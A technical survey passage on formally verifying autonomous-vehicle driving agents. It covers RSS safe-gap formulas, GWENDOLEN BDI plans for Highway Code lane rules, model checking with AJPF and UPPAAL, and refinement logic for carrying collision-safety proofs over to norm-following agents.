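A better-known gap rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It uses the same worst case as Loos and colleagues. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) prints the RSS formula in full. In the symbols used above, the minimum gap is

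εv_f + Aε²/2 + (v_f + Aε)²/(2b) − v_l²/(2B).

Expanding the square gives the condition of Loos and colleagues, so RSS also requires 55.1 metres in the example. A follower with a smaller gap must make a "proper response", which means braking at b or harder, as in the first option of the hybrid program. Strauss and Mitsch proved with KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, that two cars in the same lane never collide under these rules.

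RSS differs more in its purpose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident, since a car boxed in on all sides cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. They present RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care, so its rules also help to decide who was to blame for a collision.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers and regulators to agree on the values of the constants. The value of b is especially important. If b is set higher than some cars can manage, the guarantee fails for those cars. If it is set very low, the car must leave gaps so long that other drivers will keep pulling into them.

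## Writing "keep left unless overtaking" as goals and contexts

The safety constraints determine when a car may accelerate or change lane, but not when it should. Dennis and colleagues wrote two short programs to decide this in GWENDOLEN, a language for BDI agents. One keeps a car at the speed limit in a single lane, and the other changes lanes according to the Highway Code. The lane-changing program has no plans for speed, so a complete driving agent would need both.

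### How the agent runs a plan

Every GWENDOLEN plan has the form

trigger : {guard} ← body

The trigger is an event, such as adopting a goal or gaining or losing a belief, and the body lists the steps to take. A guard can require the agent to lack a belief as well as to have one. This plan comes from the single-lane program:

```
+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {B can_accelerate} ← perf(accelerate), wait;
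```

Here `+!` marks a new goal, `B` means "the agent believes", and `perf` sends a command towards the car's controls. In English, if the goal is to be at the speed limit and the agent believes it can accelerate, it accelerates and waits a moment.

*Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) defines how such an agent runs. In each cycle, it picks an intention, looks for matching plans, carries out a step, and then reads its percepts. If several plans match, by default it takes the one the programmer wrote first. If no plan matches a change in its beliefs, it ignores the change.

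The word "achieve" in the example means the goal lasts until the agent believes it has reached it. If a plan finishes without success, the agent rechecks the guards on its plans and chooses again. GWENDOLEN also has perform goals, which disappear after one run of a plan, whether or not the plan worked.

When information is missing, the agent evaluates its guards without the corresponding belief. If the percept "safe right" never arrives, the agent doesn't pull out, which is the cautious outcome. But if "car ahead in left lane" never arrives, the agent treats the left lane as empty, and only the separate condition "safe left" stops it from moving into another vehicle.

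### The single-lane agent

The single-lane agent starts with one goal, to be at the speed limit. A separate rule defines "can accelerate": the gap is safe and the driver is pressing neither pedal. The agent has seven plans:

- If it can accelerate, it does so, waits, and checks whether it has reached the limit.
- If it can't, it suspends the intention until it can. GWENDOLEN writes this as `*can_accelerate`. The agent can work on other intentions in the meantime.
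- When it reaches the limit, it holds its speed, provided that "can accelerate" is still true. The goal then ends.
- When its speed falls below the limit, it adopts the goal again.
- When it loses the belief "safe", it brakes, unless the driver is already braking.
- When the driver presses the accelerator, it accelerates, but only if the gap is safe and the driver isn't also braking.
- When the driver presses the brake, it brakes.

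The driver can therefore overrule the agent in every way except by accelerating when the gap is unsafe. *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a later GWENDOLEN agent that drives a simulated taxi and treats the human differently. When the taxi meets an obstacle it can't avoid, the agent hands over control only if it believes the human is ready. Otherwise it sounds an alarm and brakes.

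The motorway agent's braking plan misses a case. If the gap becomes unsafe while the driver is already braking, the agent leaves the braking to the driver. If the driver then releases the pedal too early, no plan makes the car brake again, because the loss of "safe" that would trigger one has already happened. The agent still won't accelerate, but the proof by Loos and colleagues also requires a car to brake at b or harder whenever the gap is unsafe. The driver may brake more gently than that even before releasing the pedal.

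### From measurements to percepts

The abstraction engine, which supplies the agent's percepts, is also a small GWENDOLEN program. The "safe" percepts reach it already calculated, and it passes them on. The main conversions are these:

| Measurement | Percept | When the engine adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | at speed limit | The speed is above the limit |
| Distance to the car in front | car ahead in lane | The distance is under 200 yards (183 metres) |
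| Distance to the car in front in the lane to the left | car ahead in left lane | The distance is under 200 yards |
| Lane number | in leftmost lane | The car is in lane 0 and not between lanes |
| Whether the car is between lanes | changed lane | The car finishes crossing |

The engine also passes commands in the other direction. For "change right", it adds one to the current lane number and has the control system move the vehicle to that lane.

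Several of these conversions affect whether the car follows the Highway Code. Because the engine adds "at speed limit" only when the car is above the limit, the agent accelerates until it is speeding and then holds that speed. At 2 m/s², with a reading every half second, it could exceed the limit by 1 m/s (about 2 mph). The problem is bigger if the limit drops from 70 to 50 mph, because the agent already believes it is at the limit and has no plan to slow down. Obeying the speed limit is a MUST rule, so the car would be breaking the law while keeping a safe distance.

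Dennis and colleagues intend "car ahead in lane" to mean a car that the agent wants to overtake, but the engine compares only distances. A car travelling 10 mph faster than a lorry would pull out about 40 seconds before reaching it. The agent would also pull out for a car 150 metres ahead that was moving faster than its own.

Lane 0 is always the leftmost lane in this program, so if a red X closed that lane, the agent would still have the goal of moving into it. To prevent the move, something outside the program would have to withhold the percept "safe left".

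### Two contexts

The lane-changing agent has two contexts, "moving left" and "overtaking". Each is a belief that the agent itself adds and removes. Adding "moving left" triggers the goal "in leftmost lane", and adding "overtaking" triggers the goal "overtaken". When the agent leaves a context, it drops the corresponding goal.

The contexts are needed because achieve goals persist until the agent reaches them. Suppose the car is in the middle lane, waiting to move back left after passing a lorry, when it comes up behind a slower car and needs to move right. If the old goal stayed active, the agent could steer left as soon as the left lane cleared, even partway through the new manoeuvre. Leaving the "moving left" context removes that goal even though the agent hasn't reached it.

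A perform goal switches the agent from one context to the other. Its plan locks the intention, removes the old context, adds the new one and unlocks the intention. The agent works on no other intention during the lock, so no other plan can run while the agent has neither context.

The remaining plans say how to pursue each goal. Apart from the two that drop a goal, each applies only in the matching context.

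| Goal | What the agent believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| in leftmost lane | The left lane is safe and has no car ahead | Changes left and waits for "changed lane" |
| in leftmost lane | The left lane is not safe | Waits for "safe left" |
| in leftmost lane | There is a car ahead in the left lane | Waits for "clear left" |
| in leftmost lane | The context is no longer "moving left" | Drops the goal |
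| overtaken | There is a car ahead, the right lane is safe, and this is not the rightmost lane | Changes right, waits for "changed lane", then adds the belief "overtaken" |
| overtaken | There is a car ahead, the right lane is not safe, and this is not the rightmost lane | Waits for "safe right" |
| overtaken | There is no car ahead | Switches to "moving left" |
| overtaken | This is the rightmost lane | Switches to "moving left" |
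| overtaken | The context is no longer "overtaking" | Drops the goal |

"Clear left" is a belief that the agent maintains for itself. It adds the belief when the car ahead in the left lane disappears, and removes it when another appears. The agent needs this belief because a GWENDOLEN intention waits for a belief to become true, but here the agent is waiting for a percept to go away.

The conditions "safe left" and "safe right" are the safety constraints. The other conditions serve the norm or keep the program's steps in order. For example, the agent doesn't move left behind a lorry if it would soon have to pull out again to overtake it, even if there is plenty of room.

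When a wait ends, the agent goes back to the list and tests every guard again before any lane change, because the waiting plan has no further steps and the agent still hasn't reached its goal. If the car ahead has turned off by the time the right lane is safe, the agent switches to "moving left" instead of pulling out.

The plans that change lane also use a lock, under which the agent removes any old "changed lane" percept and then sends the command to move. If a percept from the previous lane change were still there, the agent would believe it had finished the new one before starting it. However, the lock only stops other intentions from interrupting. In one variant of GWENDOLEN that Dennis describes, new percepts go straight into the agent's beliefs on every cycle, so in principle "safe right" could disappear after the agent tests the guard but before it sends the command.

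### Overtaking a lorry

The table below traces the printed program as a car catches up with a lorry in the left lane. The car has to wait at first because a van is passing in the middle lane. The printed program lists no initial beliefs, so the trace assumes that the agent starts with the belief "moving left", without which it would never react to the lorry.

| Situation | Change in percepts | Beliefs | Goal | Action |
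|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left lane is clear | "in leftmost lane" is present | moving left | None, since the car is already in the left lane | None |
| The lorry is under 200 yards ahead | Gains "car ahead in lane" | overtaking (replaces "moving left") | overtaken | Waits for "safe right" |
| The van has gone | Gains "safe right" | overtaking | overtaken | Changes right |
| The car is in the middle lane, with clear road ahead | Gains "changed lane" and "car ahead in left lane"; loses "in leftmost lane" and "car ahead in lane" | overtaking, overtaken | None, since the agent believes "overtaken" | None |
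| The car has passed the lorry | Loses "car ahead in left lane"; gains "safe left" | overtaking, overtaken, clear left | None | None |

The car stays in the middle lane because the agent adds the belief "overtaken" as soon as it has changed lane, while the lorry is still ahead. This belief completes the goal, so the agent stops using the plans for that goal, which are the only plans that can switch the context back to "moving left". The agent then remains in the "overtaking" context with no goal, even when the left lane is empty.

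The agent also cannot overtake again. The plan that reacts to a car ahead requires the belief "moving left", so the agent would ignore a slower car in the middle lane. If the single-lane program were also running, the agent would brake and then follow the slower car indefinitely.

Dennis and colleagues describe an agent that always tries to drive in the leftmost lane unless it wants to overtake, but the printed program doesn't do this. They describe the plans in almost the same words in the journal version, which appeared online in 2014, and mention no other way back to the left. They distribute the runnable code separately, so the mistake may exist only in print. Their published checks concern whether each lane change is safe, so in either case they would not have caught a failure to move back left.

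Deleting the step that adds "overtaken" seems to repair the program. The goal then remains in place after the lane change, and the agent goes back to its list of plans. If there is another slow car ahead, it moves right again when that is safe. If the road ahead is clear, it switches to "moving left", waits until it has passed the lorry, and returns when the left lane is safe. The repair leaves the guards on both lane changes as they were.

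The repaired agent would still change lane too often because it uses the same 200-yard threshold for pulling out and for moving back. If the next lorry were 190 metres ahead, the agent could start moving left, then try to pull out again less than two seconds later. A longer threshold for moving back would prevent this. It would also specify how large a gap between two lorries justifies returning to the left, which the Highway Code leaves open.

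### A readable program with a scattered rule

An engineer can find the mistake in the overtaking plan by reading about 45 lines of code. Alves and colleagues value GWENDOLEN plans for the same reason, calling them "transparent and explicit". Every lane change comes from a plan with a stated goal and guard, so a log can record why the agent changed lanes.

But the order of the plans also affects what the agent does, and a log of goals and beliefs wouldn't show that order. In the taxi agent, an unavoidable obstacle takes priority over a harsh environment, such as an icy road, only because the plans for the obstacle come first in the file. A programmer who rearranged the plans could change the agent's priorities without changing any of their conditions. In the motorway agent, the order is harmless. If the left lane is unsafe and also has a car ahead, the agent waits for "safe left" first.

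The rule "keep left unless overtaking" results from a goal, two contexts, the switches between them, several guards and a distance in the abstraction engine. No single line of the program states it, so a reader checking the program against the Highway Code has to work out what all these parts do together.

The encoding omits some of the Code. Dennis and colleagues encoded overtaking on the right, but the agent has no percept for a slower car ahead in the lane to its right. If it is in the left lane and there is a slower car ahead in the middle lane, nothing stops it from passing on the left, which rule 268 advises against. The agent also adopts the goal "in leftmost lane" only at the start and when it enters the "moving left" context, so if a new lane opens on its left while it is already in that context, it stays where it is. The single-lane program avoids the equivalent problem with a plan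 for readopting the speed goal.

Changes to the Code would also be awkward to implement. To follow a new rule about giving room to people stopped on the hard shoulder, the agent would need a new percept and a plan for leaving the left lane. It would also need a new context, or extra guards on the existing plans, to stop it from immediately pursuing its goal of returning left. Storing the rules outside the plans would make it easier to see what had to change.

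The agent also has no way to represent that it has broken the rule. It has beliefs about lanes, cars and its own context, but none that means "I should be further left". After the overtaking mistake, it believes both that it is overtaking and that it has overtaken, and treats neither belief as a problem. If a programmer let it detect its own violations, as some other agents do, it could recover from this mistake by switching to "moving left", and its log would record the violation.

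## Model checking the agent's decisions

A model checker could have found the mistake in the overtaking plan only if someone had first specified the property that the mistake violates. Dennis and colleagues checked the motorway agent with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for BDI agents.

### How AJPF searches the program

AJPF runs the agent's code itself, whereas most model checkers search a simplified model of a program, which the engineer has to trust matches the code. The GWENDOLEN interpreter is a Java program, and AJPF runs it on a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different continuation. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that this checking happens offline, so it doesn't slow the agent down in operation.

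The agent still needs percepts to react to. The search works like this:

1. The engineer reads the code of the abstraction engine and lists every percept it can send. The single-lane agent has four: "safe", "at speed limit", "driver accelerates" and "driver brakes". The lane-changing agent has seven.
2. A small Java program stands in for the road. Each time the agent acts, this program picks a new set of percepts at random, whatever the agent has just done.
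3. At each random choice, AJPF splits the run and follows every outcome. Four percepts give 16 combinations after each action, and seven give 128.
4. When a run reaches a state that AJPF has already explored, AJPF goes back and takes another branch. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) calls this state matching. It allows the search to end even though the car could drive forever.
5. If any run breaks the property, AJPF reports that run as a counterexample.

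In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of an agent with one plan to stop if there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if there is one. The agent may perceive an obstacle, a path, both or neither. If the programmer gives the path plan priority, the agent behaves correctly in three of these four cases but drives at the obstacle when it perceives both. Dennis describes errors like this, which occur when several things happen at once, as typical of what model checking finds.

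AJPF's property language adds these operators to □ (always) and ◇ (eventually):

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B f | The agent believes f |
| G f | The agent has the goal f |
| I f | The agent has the goal f and has selected a plan for it |
| A f | The last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it |
| P f | The percept f is true in the environment |

The language has no "for all", so a general claim has to be written as a separate property for each case. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), for example, one requirement about a robot's waypoints became 12 properties.

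### From "never happens" to "never believes"

The model checker's search does not include the road, so Dennis and colleagues check □ B ¬bad instead of □ ¬bad. They express □ B ¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens".

The formula is slightly stronger than the wording. It requires the agent to believe that all is well, while the wording, which translates to □ ¬B bad, only requires it not to believe the opposite. For a lane change, the stronger version lets the car pull out only if it believes the right lane is safe, while the weaker one stops it only if it believes the lane is unsafe. A car with a failed side sensor could pull out under the weaker version because it would have no belief that the lane is unsafe.

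Even the stronger version doesn't cover cases where the sensors are wrong or the steering fails. Dennis and colleagues partly address this by adding explicit assumptions. In one example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a trapped person. They used AJPF to show that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.

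### What AJPF proved about the motorway agent

For the single-lane agent, Dennis and colleagues proved that the car accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

For the lane-changing agent, they proved that the car changes lane only if it believes that side is safe:

□(A change right → B safe right) ∧ □(A change left → B safe left)

Both use the stronger kind of belief, so a missing percept prevents the action. The results are unsurprising because every plan that accelerates or changes lane has the relevant belief in its guard. The search also shows that nothing in the rest of the program, including its waits, locks and changes of context, lets the agent bypass those guards.

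The proofs depend on details of timing. Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous, so percepts change only when the agent acts, and "safe right" cannot disappear between the guard and the command. The definition of A is also awkward because "change right" remains the last action until the agent does something else. On a literal reading, the agent would have to keep believing "safe right" while it crosses. The check presumably compares the belief with the action only around the time of the command.

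Neither property says anything about braking, although the proof by Loos and colleagues requires a car to brake when the gap is unsafe. Dennis later checked a cruise-control agent for a property that does:

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

Once the car has believed that the gap is safe, it will eventually either believe this again or brake. This is still weaker than what the collision proof needs, because "eventually" could mean ten seconds later. AJPF's language can't express a deadline.

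The properties also don't say that the car keeps left. A car that stayed in the right-hand lane all day would satisfy both parts of the lane-change property, because it would never change lane. The rule "keep left unless overtaking" needs two further properties. The first is that the car pulls out only to overtake:

□(A change right → B car ahead in lane)

The guard on the overtaking plan already requires this belief. The second property is that the car tries to go back:

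□((¬B in leftmost lane ∧ ¬B car ahead in lane) → ◇(G in leftmost lane ∨ B in leftmost lane ∨ B car ahead in lane))

The property requires that if the car is out of the left lane with nothing to overtake, it eventually adopts the goal of moving left, unless it first finds itself in the left lane or catches up with another car. The printed program violates this property because after one overtake the agent stays in the middle lane with no goal. AJPF would have reported that run as a counterexample.

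Deleting the step that adds "overtaken" would remove this counterexample, but others would remain. Because the percepts are random, "in leftmost lane" can also disappear while the car is driving in the left lane with no goal. This corresponds to a new lane opening on the left, and the agent has no plan for it. The engineer would have to write a plan for this case or assume that lanes never open.

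The second property only requires the agent to try, since reaching the left lane also depends on the traffic and the steering.

### Impossible inputs and the cost of checking

Random percepts include combinations that should never occur, such as the driver braking and accelerating at once. In that case, the single-lane agent's plans make it brake. Dennis and colleagues aren't sure such cases are unrealistic, since a faulty sensor could report both.

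The extra combinations of percepts don't weaken the result for a safety property. If the agent never accelerates without believing "safe" under any combination, it never does so under the realistic ones. But the extra combinations can cause false alarms, especially for liveness properties, and they make the search much longer.

Dennis and colleagues give running times for a GWENDOLEN agent that moves a satellite into formation, but not for the motorway agent. They checked the satellite agent on a dual-core laptop in the early 2010s. The table compares some of those runs with Dennis's check of the braking property.

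| Agent and conditions | Source | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no failures | Dennis and colleagues | 33 | 10 s |
| Satellite, one thruster can fail | Dennis and colleagues | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | Dennis and colleagues | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Cruise control, every combination of percepts | Dennis | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Cruise control, some combinations ruled out | Dennis | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

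The satellite runs checked different properties, so the number of thrusters doesn't explain all of the difference. In the run with one thruster, Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that the satellite still reaches its position if its repairs work. With three thrusters, the assumptions made the formula too large for AJPF to handle in a reasonable time.

The checking still exposed cases that simulation and physical tests had missed, such as a thruster that breaks again after the agent has repaired it. Dennis and colleagues added plans to cover these cases.

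The last two rows of the table show how much time assumptions can save. Dennis assumed that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe. This cut the time by about three quarters, but the result then holds only if drivers behave as assumed. To show this, Dennis removed the agent's power to override a driver who accelerates unsafely. The altered program still passed the check with the assumptions but failed the one without them. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a monitor detected the broken assumption and issued a warning.

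Model checking was also computationally demanding in other vehicle studies. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, checked that a simulated taxi facing an unavoidable crash chooses the least damaging obstacle. One ride with three obstacles at fixed positions produced 25,465 states. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), a study of vehicles travelling in a convoy, AJPF took 12 hours to check some properties of a single agent. The researchers used a simpler model and a different tool to check properties of the whole convoy.

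Faster methods exist, though mostly for other agent languages. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), a checker built directly on an agent language's interpreter was the most efficient in earlier experiments. Yang and Holvoet (2025), in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, first generate all the states of an agent program, then pass them to NuSMV, a fast general-purpose model checker. They store transitions already calculated, so the work grows with the number of states rather than with the number of states times the number of goals. They tested this on up to three delivery robots. Applying this method to the motorway agent would require rewriting the agent in vGOAL or building a similar tool for GWENDOLEN.

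### Three junction rules in temporal logic

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, checked an agent against rules from the Highway Code itself. They took the first three of its 14 rules on junctions, as worded before the changes of January 2022:

- Rule 170: watch out for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and do not enter until there is a safe gap.
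- Rule 171: drivers MUST stop behind the line at a Stop sign with a solid white line, and should then wait for a safe gap.
- Rule 172: drivers MUST give way to traffic on the main road when they emerge from a junction with broken white lines.

They translated these into temporal logic, where p U q ("p until q") means that q eventually becomes true and p holds at every moment before that. In slightly shortened form:

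- Rule 170, entering: □((watch ∧ ¬crossing ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬crossing) U enter))
- Rule 170, giving way: □((watch ∧ crossing) → give way)
- Rule 171: stop sign → □(stop U (gap ∧ (gap U enter)))
- Rule 172: □((on road ∧ enter) ∧ ((broken line ∨ give-way sign) → give way))

The translation is easy to get wrong. In *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, an earlier stage of the work, Alves, Dennis and Fisher ended rule 170 with "eventually enter", which would let a car enter after the gap had closed. The later version prevents this by requiring the gap to last until the car enters, but that depends on other road users. If a cyclist rides into the gap and the car correctly waits, the formula is false. A formula that restricts only the car, such as □(enter → (gap ∧ ¬crossing)), would avoid both problems.

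The formula for rule 171 has a more serious fault, because it allows a car that finds a gap when it reaches the Stop sign to enter the junction without stopping, which the rule forbids. This happens because "p until q" is true immediately if q is already true. The formula for rule 172 has "and" where it needs "if", so as printed it requires the car to be entering the junction at every moment.

A model checker can't detect faults like these, because the formula is its definition of correct behaviour. The faults did limited harm in this case because Alves and colleagues used the formulas as a guide when they built two versions of the junction, then wrote separate properties for each version.

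### Two versions of the junction

Alves and colleagues built the first version in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. One automaton represents the car, another the junction, and three small ones the sign, the road users and the safe gap. The car approaches, reads the sign and watches for road users. If somebody is crossing, it waits and looks again. Otherwise, it checks for a safe gap and enters if there is one or waits if there isn't.

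The clock limits how long each step can take. For example, the car watches for at most three time units and waits for at most five. The Highway Code has no such figures, so Alves and colleagues estimated them from the number of directions a driver has to look in.

UPPAAL confirmed 18 properties, none of which took more than about a hundredth of a second:

- One says that the model never gets stuck.
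- Four concern the order of events, for example that the car enters after the junction tells it that it may.
- Four say that the clock stays within its limits. These mainly confirm that the model works as designed, so they don't show that the limits would suit a real junction.
- Nine are the same three properties repeated for one, two and three road users. The most important is that the car has not entered while somebody is crossing.

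Alves and colleagues used AJPF to check the second version, a GWENDOLEN agent on a 3 × 3 grid. The environment randomly sets which sign the car meets, whether anyone is crossing and whether there is a safe gap. In the scenario they checked, one road user is in a square the car might enter and two are out of its way. AJPF confirmed 12 properties, and each search took six to ten seconds and produced only 703 new states.

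The most useful of the 12 properties resembles the motorway ones. It requires that the car enter the junction only if it believes there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. Several others are weaker because they require only that the car lacks a certain belief. For example, one requires that the car enter only if it does *not* believe the junction is busy.

Two of the 12 were supposed to show that the agent selects the right rule for each sign. The first is:

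(B sign ∧ B stopped) → □ G enter under rules 170 and 171

As printed, the formula has no "always" at the front, so it applies only to the start of a run. At that point the agent doesn't yet believe it has stopped, so the formula is true whatever the agent does later. Adding "always" would make it false, because the agent also adds the belief "stopped" at a give-way sign, where it adopts a different goal. The property for rule 172 also lacks an initial "always". The agent's log is better evidence, since it records which rule the agent selected.

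Another problem with the belief "stopped" is that the agent adds it as soon as it reads the sign, without sending any command to brake. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no driving behaviour, so they don't verify speed, trajectory or collision avoidance. As a result, none of the 30 properties shows that the car stops at a Stop sign, although rule 171 legally requires it to.

The scenario also has only one agent, the car, and treats a "safe gap" as a random yes or no. Measuring the gap in metres would need a logic of space as well as time. Alves and colleagues kept the grid small partly because checking scales badly as the grid grows. They matched the two versions by hand, with a table that pairs states and messages in UPPAAL with beliefs and actions in GWENDOLEN. The clock limits have no counterpart in the agent, so the UPPAAL results about timing don't carry over to it.

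The work shows that a small agent can follow a few rules from the Code in a form that a model checker can search within seconds. Adding more rules may introduce conflicts between them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes using UPPAAL to look for these conflicts before building the rules into an agent.

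## When safety results survive the addition of norms

Loos and colleagues' collision proof covers moving cars, and Dennis and colleagues' model checking covers a program's decisions. Neither result on its own shows that a car programmed with the Highway Code's lane rules avoids collisions. To show this, an engineer has to establish that the new agent takes only actions the verified controller could already have taken.

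### The refinement argument

Let s be the state of the traffic, C(s) the set of actions the verified controller permits in that state, and N(s) the set of actions the agent with norms may take. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that cars accelerate at up to 2 m/s², that all of them can brake at 5 m/s², and that none can brake harder than 8 m/s². Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, so the safe gap is 55.1 metres. If the actual gap is 80 metres, C(s) contains every acceleration from −8 to 2 m/s². If it is 50 metres, C(s) contains only −8 to −5 m/s², so the car behind has to brake. An agent that holds its speed has N(s) = {0}, which is inside C(s) at 80 metres but not at 50.

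If N(s) lies inside C(s) in every state the new system can reach, the collision proof carries over:

1. The new system starts in a state where the old one could have started. For the motorway, this means that each car starts safely behind the next.
2. The agent picks an action from N(s). Because the action is also in C(s), the old controller could have picked it.
3. The cars move according to the same physics, so the old system could have reached the same next state.
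4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as the cars drive.

Every run of the new system is also a run of the old one, so none contains a collision, and the braking-distance analysis does not need to be redone.

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use a logic that can express this directly. They write α ≤ β for "α refines β", which means that every state program α can reach is one that β can also reach. The central axiom is

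α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ).

If α refines β and φ holds after every run of β, then φ holds after every run of α. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) explains that the formula α ≤ β compares the behaviour of two programs, whereas [α]φ describes the states that one program reaches. Since α ≤ β doesn't depend on φ, a single proof of refinement transfers every safety property of β, such as collision avoidance, to α.

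Two further rules of the logic cover many traffic norms:

- (?φ ≤ ?ψ) ↔ (φ → ψ). A stricter test refines a looser one. For example, "change right if it is safe and there is a car ahead" refines "change right if it is safe".
- α ≤ α ∪ β. Removing an option from a choice is always a refinement.

Prebet and Platzer also prove that refining one part of a program refines the whole program if that part sits inside ordinary sequences, choices and loops. An engineer can therefore compare just the old and new control steps, without analyzing the equations of motion.

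### Why liveness can be lost

Refinement removes runs, possibly including those in which the car reaches its destination. Prebet and Platzer write ⟨α⟩φ for "some run of α reaches φ". Results of this form transfer only from the refined program to the original, whereas safety results transfer from the original to the refined program.

A liveness property that held in every run of the old system would carry over, as long as the new system's runs didn't stop early. But a control envelope rarely has such a property. The motorway envelope lets a car brake to a standstill and stay there, so "the car eventually passes the lorry" is already false in some runs. The car *can* pass the lorry, but a norm may remove that possibility. Suppose the agent follows a strict version of rule 133 and never makes another driver slow down. In heavy traffic, every gap in the next lane might pass the safety test but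 fail the norm. The car would then stay safely behind the lorry until the traffic thinned out.

The motorway agent's overtaking mistake is another example. After one overtake, the printed program leaves the car in the middle lane indefinitely. This doesn't violate the refinement condition, because the safety constraints never require a car to move left.

Variables added for the new behaviour can cause this kind of failure by accident. Prebet and Platzer describe a snippet that tests whether a new variable x is 0 and then sets it to 1. Inside a loop, the test fails on the second pass and the run ends, even though the snippet looks harmless because nothing else in the program uses x. The belief "overtaken", which keeps the motorway agent in the middle lane, also looks harmless because the gap conditions don't depend on it.

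An engineer who adds norms therefore has to check liveness again, with explicit assumptions about the traffic.

### Joining the two results

For the motorway agent, the argument needs several premises, and they come from different places.

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A car that always acts within C(s) never collides | Proof by Loos and colleagues |
| The agent accelerates or changes lane only if it believes this is safe | Model checking by Dennis and colleagues |
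| When the agent believes an action is safe, it is | Assumed |
| The belief is recent enough when the car acts on it | Assumed |
| If the gap is unsafe, the car brakes at b or harder | Not checked |
| The programs for speed and lane changes are also safe together | Not checked |

The second and third premises, □(A accelerate → B safe) and □(B safe → safe), together imply □(A accelerate → safe).

Dennis and colleagues used a theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, to confirm this kind of deduction for their rescue robot. For the motorway agent, they explain the link in words and say they assume "among other things" that the percept "safe" is correct. The remaining rows of the table list some of the other assumptions, each of which can be false while the properties they checked remain true.

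### A belief that is wrong or out of date

The agent can wrongly conclude that it is safe because of a mistake in the calculation, such as the missing term in the printed gap formula, or because of a sensor error. Suppose the agent's car is travelling at 30 m/s, 56 metres behind another car, and its radar measures the other car's speed as 30 m/s when it is really 28 m/s. The agent calculates a safe gap of 55.1 metres, so it accelerates, but the true safe gap is about 62 metres. If the car in front now brakes as hard as possible, the agent's car hits it at about 8 m/s (18 mph).

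An engineer can allow for the sensor's error by calculating the gap with the worst values it permits, in this case a lower speed for the car in front than the one measured.

Delay is more dangerous in this example. The proof allows ε seconds between one decision and the next, and the sensor reading, the agent's reasoning and the command to the engine must all fit into that time. Suppose ε is 0.5 seconds but these steps take 1.5 seconds. Both cars are doing 30 m/s with a gap of 56 metres, and the car in front starts to brake hard just after the reading. The agent's car accelerates for 1.5 seconds before it reacts, and hits the other car at about 21 m/s (47 mph). With that delay, the safe gap would have been about 100 metres.

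Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous, so model checking could not reveal the delay. An engineer has to measure it on the actual computer, under the heaviest load expected, and set ε accordingly.

### Waiting when the car should brake

The proof treats waiting as an action because the car keeps its last acceleration. An agent whose only plan is to wait would satisfy both of the properties that Dennis and colleagues checked, since it never accelerates or changes lane. Suppose it is doing 70 mph and comes up behind a lorry doing 60 mph. The gap becomes unsafe at about 75 metres, and C(s) then requires the car to brake. The car keeps its speed instead and hits the lorry about 17 seconds later.

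The real agent has a plan to brake when it loses the belief "safe", unless the driver is already braking. But the plan only sends the command "brake", and in the simulation the software below the agent chooses a random braking value, while the proof requires a value of at least b. AJPF can't distinguish gentle braking from hard braking, because the agent uses the same action for both.

The simplest repair is to have the control system, rather than the agent, always brake at b or harder when the gap condition fails, unless the car has already stopped. An agent that does nothing then stays within C(s).

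### Two programs in one car

Dennis and colleagues checked the speed program and the lane-change program separately. Suppose a car runs both. It is travelling at 30 m/s in the left lane, with a clear road ahead, and starts to move into the right lane 45 metres behind a car going the same speed. The test for entering a lane requires only about 34 metres here, so it permits the lane change. The speed program checks the gap in the lane the car is leaving, which is safe, and accelerates.

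Each program follows its own rule, but the combination is outside C(s). In the proof by Loos and colleagues, a car crossing between lanes belongs to both and must satisfy the gap condition in each. If the gap in the new lane is 45 metres, the car must brake. If it instead accelerates for half a second and the car in front brakes as hard as possible, they collide at about 10 m/s (22 mph).

The percept "safe" should therefore cover every lane the car occupies, and the model checker should search the combined program. That search would be much bigger because the two programs have 11 percepts in total, giving 2,048 combinations after each action, compared with 16 and 128 for the separate programs.

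When checking every possible run would be too slow, simulation can test several rules at once on some of them. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) propose this for the Highway Code in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, because a design may satisfy each rule individually but not all of them together. For a car turning left, a program would check the recorded simulation to see whether the car had been indicating, whether a pedestrian was in front of it and whether it had stayed behind a cyclist. They want to concentrate the tests where a proof is most likely to mislead, such as at the limits of its assumptions or where two separately proved properties require different actions. The paper is a plan, with no results yet on how many faults this would find.

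### Prohibitions and obligations

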